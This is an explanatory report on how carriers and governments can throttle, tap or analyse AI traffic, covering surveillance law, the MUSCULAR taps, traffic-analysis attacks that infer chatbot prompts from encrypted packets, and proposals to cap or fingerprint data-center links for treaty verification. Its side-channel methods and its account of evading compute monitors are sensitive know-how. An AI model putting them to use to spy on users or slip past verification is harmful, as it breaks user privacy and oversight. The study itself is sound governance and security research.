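Federal communications law no longer prevents an American access provider from throttling an AI company's chatbot, whether over a payment dispute or because it objects to the company's work. California's law does, for customers there. The provider would also have to be honest with customers about the throttling. The Federal Trade Commission sued AT&T for slowing customers who had bought "unlimited" data plans, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $60 million. If the provider sold a competing chatbot, antitrust law might apply too. No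 court has decided a case about throttling an AI service.

For peering and transit links, dark fiber and most negotiated wavelengths, the carrier's contract with the AI company largely determines when the carrier can end service. Most links that carry training traffic are of these kinds, so the contract is the AI company's main protection. If the link is a standard common-carrier circuit, the AI company could instead complain to the FCC that the carrier's refusal was unreasonable.

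The government would find it harder to order the same thing. The FCC can revoke a carrier's authority, but that would affect all of the carrier's customers, and the AI company could move to another carrier. The Covered List is a narrower tool for acting against a developer with foreign ties, but it applies to communications equipment and services, and whether a chatbot counts as either is untested. The FCC's current notice would also not stop access providers from carrying a listed company's web traffic, at least under its main proposals.

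In 2024 Congress passed a law specifically to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business. The law threatened penalties for app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available, but not for carriers. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Congress could write a similar law for a foreign AI service, which would again be easier to enforce against hosting companies than against thousands of access providers. The constitutional case for such a law would be weaker against an American company, since the court relied heavily on the risk that China would collect Americans' data.

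Officials could also quietly ask a carrier to act voluntarily, and it may agree, especially if it needs licenses from the same government. In 2024, however, the Supreme Court held in a case brought by the National Rifle Association that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. An AI company could rely on that ruling if it could prove coercion and if the courts treated its model's output as protected speech, a question they have not settled.

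If a training run uses only the company's own fiber, the government has no carrier to instruct. It would have to give its order to the company, or invoke section 706. The wire provision covers "any facility", not just those of common carriers, so on its face it could reach a private link between two data centers. The statute provides for compensating the owners if the government uses or controls their link, but it doesn't mention compensation if the president only closes it.

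## What a carrier can read

A carrier can copy the traffic on a link without interrupting it. The copy may reveal the content, such as the text of a question or the numbers in a gradient, or only the metadata. Metadata includes which addresses exchanged traffic, when they did so, how much they sent and the size of the packets. Encryption hides the content from anyone without the key. It hides much less of the metadata, because routers need addresses to deliver packets and encrypted data takes up about as much space as the original.

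### The taps on Google's and Yahoo's links

In the best-documented case of spying on traffic between data centers, the Washington Post reported on 30 October 2013 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped the links between Google's data centers around the world, and between Yahoo's. The report used documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The agencies called the program MUSCULAR. Statewatch's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* quotes the Post as reporting that they were copying "entire data flows" from undisclosed interception points. According to Iowa Public Radio's *NSA has broken Google and Yahoo data centers*, NSA collectors sent back 181,280,466 new records in the 30 days to 9 January 2013. Some showed only who had emailed whom and when, while others contained text,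 audio or video.

Google's chief legal officer complained that the government had intercepted data from "our private fiber networks" (Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013)). Like Microsoft's "dedicated" fiber, these "private" networks still involved carriers. In November 2013 the New York Times reported that people familiar with Google's and Yahoo's networks suspected the agencies had gone through the carriers that owned the cables, particularly Level 3. Level 3, now part of Lumen, replied that it gave governments access to customer data only when legally required. Nobody has publicly confirmed which carrier, if any, helped.

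The taps were productive because the companies encrypted connections with their users but not most of the traffic between their own sites. A hand-drawn NSA slide marked the point where Google's servers removed the encryption. The secret court that supervises much of the NSA's domestic collection had no oversight of the taps because they were outside the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers*.

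Google was already speeding up its plan to encrypt these links in the summer of 2013. Microsoft promised in December 2013 to encrypt its own, and Yahoo finished encrypting its links by the end of March 2014. A tap on these links today would collect mostly encrypted data.

### Who holds the keys

MACsec, which Meta uses between its buildings, works on a single link. The equipment at one end encrypts the contents of each Ethernet frame, including the internet addresses, and the equipment at the other end decrypts them. Someone tapping the fiber can still see the hardware addresses of the two machines and the length and timing of each frame. IPsec works at the network layer. A gateway at each site encrypts whole packets and puts them inside new ones addressed to the other gateway. Any ordinary network can carry these packets, but every carrier on the route can see the gateways' addresses and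 how much data they exchange. Some optical equipment encrypts everything the light carries, including the gaps between frames, so a busy link looks the same as an idle one.

With dark fiber, the customer runs the equipment at both ends and holds the encryption keys. The amplifiers in the carrier's huts don't weaken this protection, because they boost the light without decoding it. With lit service, the customer can get the same protection by encrypting its traffic before handing it over. If it buys encryption as part of the service, its data enters the carrier's equipment unencrypted. Some carriers let customers manage the keys, but the customer still has to trust the carrier's equipment that uses them.

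| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | What the carrier can see |
|---|---|---|
| Dark fiber with the customer's MACsec | Customer | Frame sizes and timing, if it attaches a tap |
| Dark fiber with the customer's optical encryption | Customer | That the link is in use |
| Lit service, customer encrypts first with IPsec | Customer | Gateway addresses, volume, packet sizes and timing |
| Lit service with the carrier's encryption | Carrier, or customer through the carrier's equipment | Potentially everything |
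| Chatbot over the public internet | User's device and the service, or its content-delivery network | Addresses, usually the service's name, packet sizes and timing |

An agency could also store encrypted data and try to decrypt it years later, perhaps with a quantum computer. This makes more sense for conversations than for training. Recording the 1.6 Tbit/s link in the earlier example would take about 17 petabytes of storage a day in each direction, and the gradients would be of little use by the time anyone could read them.

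### What encrypted chatbot traffic gives away

Chatbot traffic is unusually revealing because chatbots send an answer while they are still writing it. In 2024, *What Was Your Prompt?*, by Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, pointed out that many services sent each token separately, so the size of each encrypted packet showed the token's length. Lengths alone leave far too many possibilities, because even a short sentence with two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has nearly 800,000 grammatical versions by the researchers' count. They trained a language model to find the most likely text, which was easier because chatbots reuse the same phrases and style.

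The researchers reconstructed 29% of the answers accurately and identified the topic of 55%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, gives 27% and 53% for the same study, probably from a later version. The team demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. It rated 11 of the 16 services it examined as vulnerable and three as possibly vulnerable, with Google's Bard and GitHub's Copilot the exceptions. The team assumed English text, no padding (random filler that disguises a packet's size) and an observer between the user and the service. Cloudflare began padding its AI products' answers in March 2024.

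#### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted traffic reveals that a person is discussing a particular subject, which is closer to what a government might want to know. The two Microsoft researchers sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeated many times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognize the subject from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

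The paper scores its classifiers with a measure that is high only when a classifier finds most of the target conversations and raises few false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50%. The paper reports scores above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but its table shows 13 at 98% or higher and four more above 97%. The classifiers scored 82–84% on Google's Gemini models and 71–78% on Amazon's Nova models. Part of the difference comes from how a provider sends its answers. On GPT-4o mini, the classifiers scored 98.6% when OpenAI hosted the model and 93.4% when Microsoft did.

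Target conversations would be much rarer in a carrier's traffic than in the test, so the researchers also estimated the results with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. For 17 models, they calculated that the attack could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They advise caution about these figures, and the sample was too small to establish them. Even a classifier that made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true error rate of about 1 in 3,900. At that rate it would raise two or three false alarms for every target conversation, while catching only one target in five. More than nine in ten of the people it flagged would be flagged wrongly, though a police force could still use the list to decide whom to watch more closely.

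McDonald and Bar Or started warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while some other providers declined or didn't answer. All the published scores predate the fixes. The researchers tested three defenses:

- **Padding** lowered the score for Microsoft's GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%.
- **Sending tokens in groups of five** lowered the score for OpenAI's version from 98.2% to 94.8%, though it worked much better on most other models tested.
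- **Adding fake packets** lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

These small improvements matter because at 10,000 to one even a slightly worse classifier produces many more false alarms. The researchers judged that padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. They also found that classifiers improved with more data, and a carrier can collect far more than they did.

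#### Later experiments

*NetEcho* tried to recover whole conversations despite such defenses. The team examined seven common ways of building a chatbot application and found full defenses in only one. In medical and legal applications, they recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. They counted text as recovered if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so the figure doesn't mean they read 70% of the words. The observer had to know which application the victim was using and collect sample conversations from it beforehand. A carrier could collect these by opening an account, but would have to repeat the work for each application. General-purpose chatbots also cover a much wider range of subjects than the medical and legal applications tested.

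Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. From encrypted traffic alone, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. For the type of request, such as writing code or summarizing a text, the abstract gives 76.7%, but in the stricter test, which used only the answers and prompts the classifier had never seen, accuracy was 67.4%, against 16.7% for guessing. They also recorded groups of cooperating agents. From one agent's traffic, they identified the group's task, out of ten kinds, with 66.5% to 78% accuracy, depending on how the agents were organized.

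Despite the paper's title, the team tested small open models on its own server and gave the classifier the complete list of possible answers. A commercial service, with thousands of users and a variable load, would produce noisier traffic. Knowing the model's name also adds little for an access provider, which can usually see the service's name.

*Detecting Shadow AI* notes that this kind of surveillance requires a capture point on the network path and separately trained classifiers for each agent and provider, and that its results are only probable. An access provider already has the capture point and knows which subscriber is behind each connection. A transit carrier may see only some of the packets and usually can't tell which subscriber they belong to.

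### What a training run might reveal

Some of this also applies to training. In the earlier example of two sites training a 1-trillion-parameter model, each site sends 16 terabits every 10 seconds. If the operator uses MACsec, someone with a tap can still measure those bursts. The interval between bursts shows how long a step takes, and the dates the pattern starts and stops show how long the run lasts. A gap suggests a failure, and a change in the size of the bursts suggests a new model or a different training method.

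The observer couldn't read the model's size directly, because a burst's size depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits per parameter. Sixteen terabits could be a 1-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, a 4-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits or a 500-billion-parameter model at 32 bits. The computing used is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the tokens processed per step, which never cross the link. The two batch sizes compared earlier, for Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design and for DeepSeek v3, differ by a factor of 17, so a wrong guess could put the estimate off by as much. An observer who also knew how many chips the sites had could do better. An inspector using a tap installed by agreement could ask the operator for the missing numbers.

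Low-communication methods make the pattern fainter. Decoupled DiLoCo sends a small piece of the model at every step, and this steady flow could look like one site backing up its files to another. The operator can also fill idle capacity with meaningless data or use optical encryption that hides the gaps in traffic. On a company's own fiber this costs little, since it has already paid for the capacity.

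Nobody appears to have published a test of any of this on traffic between AI data centers. The closest experiments concern federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server. In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tried to use packet sizes and timing to distinguish two types of neural network. One classifier identified all 23 test recordings correctly, and two others made one mistake each (95.7%). But the experiment ran on one PC. The team also trained one type of network on pictures and the other on sunspot records, so the classifiers may have distinguished the tasks rather than the networks.

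*FLARE* (2025) did something similar over Wi-Fi. *FLINT* (2026), which worked with 5G radio signals, found that coarse traffic statistics weren't enough to distinguish modern model families. None of these studies tried to estimate a model's size or the computing used to train it.

### Traffic that takes the wrong route

A carrier can also receive traffic that was never meant to cross its network. Networks generally accept the routes their neighbors announce through BGP, and routers prefer the most specific route available. If a network announces a small block of addresses that belongs to someone else, it can attract traffic for that block from much of the internet. If it then forwards the packets to the right place, it can copy them on the way, and users may notice only a delay.

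In an apparent mistake on 6 June 2019, Safe Host, a Swiss data-center company, passed more than 70,000 routes to China Telecom, which announced them to the rest of the internet. For about two hours, some of the traffic bound for large mobile operators in Switzerland, the Netherlands and France went through China Telecom's network. Doug Madory, then at Oracle, documented the incident. No evidence has emerged that China Telecom copied the data. But the diverted traffic was flowing toward users, as chatbot answers do, and the chatbot experiments mostly analyze answers.

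Route origin validation protects against some diversions. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it and how small the announced pieces may be. Networks that check these records reject announcements that don't match. This works well against a network that falsely claims to be the origin, but less well against a leak like Safe Host's, because leaked routes can name the correct origin even though the path to it is wrong. A newer type of record, in which each network lists its upstream providers, would catch many of those leaks, but networks are only starting to use it.

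Encrypted traffic stays encrypted when it is diverted, unless the attacker can impersonate the service. Attackers have done this by briefly diverting a website's traffic and using it to convince a certificate authority that they owned the site. Certificate authorities now have to check ownership from several places on the internet, which makes this attack harder. Private training links can't be diverted this way.

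### Orders to help

The US government compels American companies to help with foreign surveillance mainly under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets it collect the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the program's rules once a year but not individual targets. The government can compel carriers to give access to communications crossing the internet's "backbone", and email providers and others to hand over the communications of a particular address (Grayer 2026, *FISA*).

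The second power is much more useful for AI services, because a carrier could supply only encrypted packets and their metadata, while the company running the chatbot could supply the text. The law covers companies that store or process data for customers, which probably includes chatbot providers, though there is no public record of whether any has received such an order. The law is poorly suited to collecting training traffic, because gradients passing between two sites of an American company aren't a foreigner's communications. A foreign developer that rented chips in the United States would be more exposed to such orders.

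Congress widened the list of companies when it renewed the law in April 2024. The government can now also order help from any other service provider with access to "equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The law exempts homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. The New York Times reported that the change followed a court ruling in favor of a data-center operator that had refused to comply. If that account is right, the government can now order help from a building's landlord as well as from the carriers and cloud companies inside it. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of company involved in that case, but Congress didn't write that limit into the definition.

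The renewal of Section 702 ran until 20 April 2026. Congress extended it briefly, first to 30 April (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026), and the authority lapsed on 12 June after the House rejected a further extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection didn't stop, because the court had approved that year's rules in March. It can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Companies are still legally required to hand over data in the meantime, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

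Before the lapse, some carriers had warned that they might stop taking part because of the legal risk. In November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the number of communications collected hadn't fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal so that companies wouldn't start refusing. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not settled as of 18 November. The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. A warrant rule would limit those searches, but by itself it wouldn't change what carriers have to provide.

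Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a warrant, with a judge's approval, for bulk interception of communications to or from people overseas, and carriers have to help carry it out. The government can also serve a company with a technical capability notice, which may require it to be able to remove encryption it has applied. The company usually can't disclose the notice. In early 2025, press reports revealed that Apple had received one covering encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption in Britain rather than weaken it.

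A carrier that sold encrypted circuits in Britain and ran the encryption itself could receive the same kind of notice. If the customer had encrypted the data with its own keys, the carrier could not remove that encryption, and the government would have to go to the customer.

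## Proposals to cap or inspect data-center traffic

Carriers and intelligence agencies can slow or copy traffic without a data center's consent. Some researchers want to use the same techniques openly, to check that AI developers keep to a law or a treaty. One approach is to cap the speed of the links between chips, so the chips can answer users' questions but can't train a large model together. Another is to copy or fingerprint the traffic, so an inspector can compare it with the work the operator has declared. The inspector, which the papers call the verifier, could be a regulator, a treaty body or the other government in a two-country agreement.

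Nobody has deployed either approach. The evidence consists of calculations, protocols on paper and one small simulation. Network speed has appeared in a government rule, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that a US executive order of October 2023 required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

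### A slow link around each pod

Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the most detailed design for a cap in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would divide a data center's chips into pods of 128. Chips within a pod would keep their fast connections of 400 Gbit/s or more, but links leaving the pod would run at about 1 Mbit/s.

The cap relies on the difference between how much data a pod sends during training and during inference. Scher and Thiergart calculated both for Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained in pods of 128 chips. At 16 bits per parameter, its gradient is about 6.5 terabits. Each training step took 6.2 seconds, so a pod that exchanged gradients at every step would need about 1 Tbit/s in each direction.

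During inference, only tokens have to cross the link. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so each token takes 17 bits. A pod processing users' prompts would receive about 40,000 tokens a second, or 0.68 Mbit/s. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

Scher and Thiergart then allowed for low-communication training. They assumed that pods could send 100 times less data in each exchange and make exchanges 100 times less often, which reduced the gap to a factor of about 150.

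| Traffic across the edge of a 128-chip pod | Speed in each direction |
|---|---|
| Training, with an exchange at every step | About 1,000,000 Mbit/s |
| Training, with the assumed 10,000-fold saving | 105 Mbit/s |
| Proposed cap | 1 Mbit/s |
| Inference on text | 0.68 Mbit/s |

A run that needs 105 Mbit/s but gets 1 Mbit/s takes about 100 times as long, the slowdown they were aiming for, so three months of training would become about 26 years. They also considered pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds a few layers of the model. Even allowing for a hundredfold saving, they found that the cap would limit training to about 1,250 tokens a second, some 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual run.

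To enforce the cap, the operator would install networking equipment with a physical switch between the very low speed and the normal high speed. Inspectors would visit at random, cameras would monitor the switches, and a metal enclosure around each pod would block radio signals. The inspectors would not need to see the operator's code, data or model.

The cap would also hinder legitimate work. Loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 Mbit/s would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest occasionally allowing high-speed transfers, for example once every 48 hours. They leave the rules for these periods to future work. Pods that produce images or video might need a higher limit and closer supervision.

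Even text can exceed the cap because of the formatting sent with each token. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a formatted token takes up about 200 bytes. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod writing answers produces about 8,000 tokens a second, so sending them formatted would require about 13 times the capped speed. Machines outside the pod would therefore have to add the formatting.

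Faster inference would also make it harder to stay under the cap. Cankaya and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens a second for each GPU. At that rate, a pod of 128 would need more than 4 Mbit/s even without formatting, unless the operator compressed the tokens. Scher and Thiergart think tokens can likely be compressed to less than one bit each. They describe their cap as an illustration rather than a recommended setting.

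They rate the approach as highly feasible and think it could be ready in under two years. Ansari is a little more guarded, rating limits in external equipment as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research, and limits built into the chips as speculative. Ansari also writes that the literature lacks a quantitative analysis of which thresholds would stop frontier training while permitting other large-scale computing. Scher and Thiergart's calculation partly fills this gap, but it covers only one model and doesn't consider scientific computing.

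The threshold matters a great deal. Ansari describes an earlier idea, from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to limit chips' communication outside an approved pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. That limit is up to 8,000 times looser than the 1 Mbit/s cap and would not slow the low-communication run in the table.

### The same cap between sites

A cap works less well on the link between two data centers. The size of the gradients exchanged in training depends on the model, not on the number of chips behind the link, but token traffic from inference grows with the number of chips. Adding chips behind the link therefore makes it harder to set a limit that blocks only training.

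A site with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, needs 3.4 Gbit/s to send the bare tokens. In the earlier example, two sites training a 1-trillion-parameter model need 1.6 Tbit/s if they synchronize at every step, so a cap of 3.4 Gbit/s would slow the run by a factor of about 470. With the schedule from Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, the run needs 33 Gbit/s and would slow only about tenfold. Sending the tokens with the usual formatting, at 200 bytes per token, would take 320 Gbit/s, and a cap that allowed this would not slow the Decoupled DiLoCo run at all.

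Carriers could help enforce such caps only to a limited extent. A carrier can cap a lit link between sites, but a cap there is the least effective at separating training from inference. A pod cap separates them better, but someone has to install and guard it inside the building, where the carrier has no equipment.

A limit on a whole site might still help prevent model theft. Scher and Thiergart compare their idea with a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to limit uploads from a data center so that thieves can't quickly copy a model. Preventing theft needs a much stricter limit, because a thief would be willing to wait ten hours for a model, while a ten-hour wait for each gradient exchange might deter a distributed training run.

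### Taps inside the data center

Inspectors could also examine the contents of traffic instead of relying on its volume. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps as one of six layers of verification. The others are security features in the chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The taps would copy data passing between chips or servers, much as the NSA copied traffic between Google's sites, but the operator would agree to the taps and help design them.

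A tap on a server link might receive 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would keep only random samples. These would include the kernels, the small programs that tell a GPU what to compute. Secured chips would rerun some of the kernels to check that the programs do what the operator claims. The chips would also compare the samples with the declared work, looking for signs that the cluster had done anything else. Baker and colleagues list this second check as an unsolved problem.

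Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but those links carry about a terabyte a second over proprietary connections, and manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to add taps. Taps between servers are easier to add but would miss traffic that stays inside a server. Both kinds would be useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the keys with the secured chips.

The safety of the operator's secrets depends on where the analysis takes place and who controls the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and run the computers, while the operator would control what information leaves the room. To make sure the taps contain no spying or sabotage functions, both sides would use the same simple, open design, and the operator could scan the devices and take apart a random sample.

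Complete coverage could require millions of taps, one for every AI chip. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues think such outside measurements are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

### A gateway that fingerprints everything

Cankaya and colleagues, in the paper mentioned above, move the inspection to the edge of the site. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on every link between the data center and the outside world, and it would process all the traffic instead of a sample. Checking would work as follows:

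1. The operator removes the outer encryption from incoming traffic and passes it to the device. Outgoing traffic takes the reverse route.
2. The device overwrites packet fields that a sender can set freely and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. This removes places where a sender could hide a message.
3. The device computes a hash of the packets' contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes, and nobody can reconstruct the data by reversing it.
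4. The hashes travel to the verifier over a separate fiber. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Both sides record when each hash arrives.
5. The operator stores the full contents for as long as the agreement requires.
6. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. For each one, the operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a secured facility, which reruns the model, rebuilds the packets and hashes them again. If the hashes match, the verifier can be confident that the cluster really did that work.

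The verifier doesn't have to check every hash. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The splitters let each side watch the other's components without interfering with them.

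Hashes don't protect text that is short enough to guess. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could recover up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month of guessing. They therefore recommend covering at least ten tokens with each hash, or hashing many packets together.

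#### Storage and testing

For a site with 100,000 GPUs, the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, and the verifier up to 200 petabytes of hashes. The paper estimates that the operator's drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. The estimate covers only one copy on bare drives, but it assumes a very wasteful format, with a separate packet and hash for every token.

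The paper's estimate covers language-model services, but training between sites could need much more storage. In the earlier two-site example, recording the gradients in one direction would take about 6,300 petabytes a year, five times as much as the text service would need, unless the operator could recompute them on request.

The operator's archive would also contain a year of users' conversations. Under the surveillance laws described in the previous section, a government might be able to order the operator to hand over some of them, even though the verifier receives only hashes.

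So far, the team has run a Python simulation that handled about 39 Mbit/s. The example site would send about 320 Gbit/s, roughly 8,000 times as much. The team would spread this load over many devices and notes that others have already built the individual parts. Researchers have made equipment that cleans up traffic at 100 Gbit/s, and Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of devices that timestamp trading data. The team expects a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

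The later checks will be harder to make exact. AI chips don't always produce identical results when they repeat a calculation, so the facility has to tolerate small differences, which weakens the check. Cankaya and colleagues call this the main remaining problem. The device is meant to make it hard to get the results of an undeclared computation out of the building, but it doesn't stop the computation itself. It works only if inspectors can be sure that the site has no other connection.

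Methods that don't use the network have already produced measurements on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and other work. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power and network traffic to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model types. Both could supplement network inspection, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who try to fool them.

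### Whether network limits would hold

The main objection to caps is that training needs less and less communication. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that this makes large runs harder to detect and shut down, because developers no longer have to put all their chips in one place. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that traffic monitoring also becomes less informative when training and inference are spread over many sites and no longer produce distinctive patterns. Even Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want to give governments a "pause button" for AI training, call the long-term use of interconnect caps "increasingly questionable" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

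Scher and Thiergart expected this objection. They doubt that better methods will completely close the gap between gradients and tokens, but they accept that regulators would have to revise the limits over time. They assumed a 10,000-fold reduction in data sent. Covenant-72B, the largest internet run described earlier, achieved a reduction of about 2,200-fold compared with exchanging 16-bit gradients at every step. However, each tenfold reduction beyond their assumption would cut the slowdown tenfold, from 100-fold to 10-fold and then to none.

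The cap could become less effective even if the gap remained. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that developers might come to use most of their computing power to generate training data with models. This is inference, so the cap would allow it.

This objection applies less to inspection, which doesn't depend on large volumes. If an undeclared run between two sites used the Decoupled DiLoCo schedule with 4-bit messages, its 8 Gbit/s of traffic would account for only about 0.3% of the packets leaving the example site, assuming full-size packets. By the Secure Gateway paper's formula, 1,000 random checks would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. This result depends on the gateway covering every link and on the later check working, and nobody has tested either under realistic conditions. Kryś, who led the 2025 critique, is a coauthor of the gateway design.

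Ansari reviews 20 hardware measures and finds that the ones most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Ansari also warns that large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller makes a more fundamental criticism. He argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing, so controlling it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure. Ansari considers this the strongest skeptical position in the literature.

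Mueller's criticism applies most strongly to attempts to control all computing, including small machines. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to computing that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for months. Kryś and colleagues argue that spreading a training run across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so export controls on chips remain useful. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblowers and records of who owns each chip would still work if training moved to many smaller sites. A government that relied only on network limits would have none of these measures to fall back on.

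### Who would control the devices

The answer affects whether a state could use the equipment to cut off a rival. The table shows what someone with full control of the equipment could do under each design.

| Design | Position | What its controller could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pod cap | Between pods inside a data center | Slow training; delay the loading of new models |
| Cap on a site's links | At the edge of the site or in a carrier's network | Slow training between sites; slow or block inference |
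| Passive optical tap | Beside the link | Copy traffic, but not interrupt it |
| Secure Gateway Device | In the path of all outside traffic | Interrupt both training between sites and inference |

A pod cap could restrict inference as well as training if a regulator made the pods small enough. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips don't have enough memory to run the Llama model at 16 bits, so a data center divided into pods of four chips could not run it efficiently. Scher and Thiergart suggest this as a way to limit very large models, but a government could apply the rule to one company and not to its competitors.

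If the verifier can change the switch settings remotely, it can slow the data center during a dispute. Having the operator set the switches on site while inspectors watch prevents this, but the verifier can then only report a violation, not slow the chips itself, and a country that wanted to leave the agreement could turn the switches back.

The Secure Gateway Device is harder to classify. It is designed to send the verifier only hashes, but it also intercepts and resends every packet. It uses up random numbers that both sides help to generate, so a verifier that stopped contributing could presumably halt the link once the stored numbers ran out, unless the agreement provided for a fallback. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

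Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification device that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement. Ansari warns that a few chip-producing states could gain control over everyone else's computing, that established AI companies could shape the rules to keep out newcomers, and that authoritarian governments could abuse the equipment. The review cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a partial model because the agency inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states but can't switch them off remotely.

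These devices would give the least new power to the country where a data center stands, because it may already be able to send officials into the building or order a carrier to cut the site's links. A foreign verifier usually can't do either, so if the agreement let it operate the switches or block the gateway, the verifier would gain a new way to interrupt a rival's AI services.
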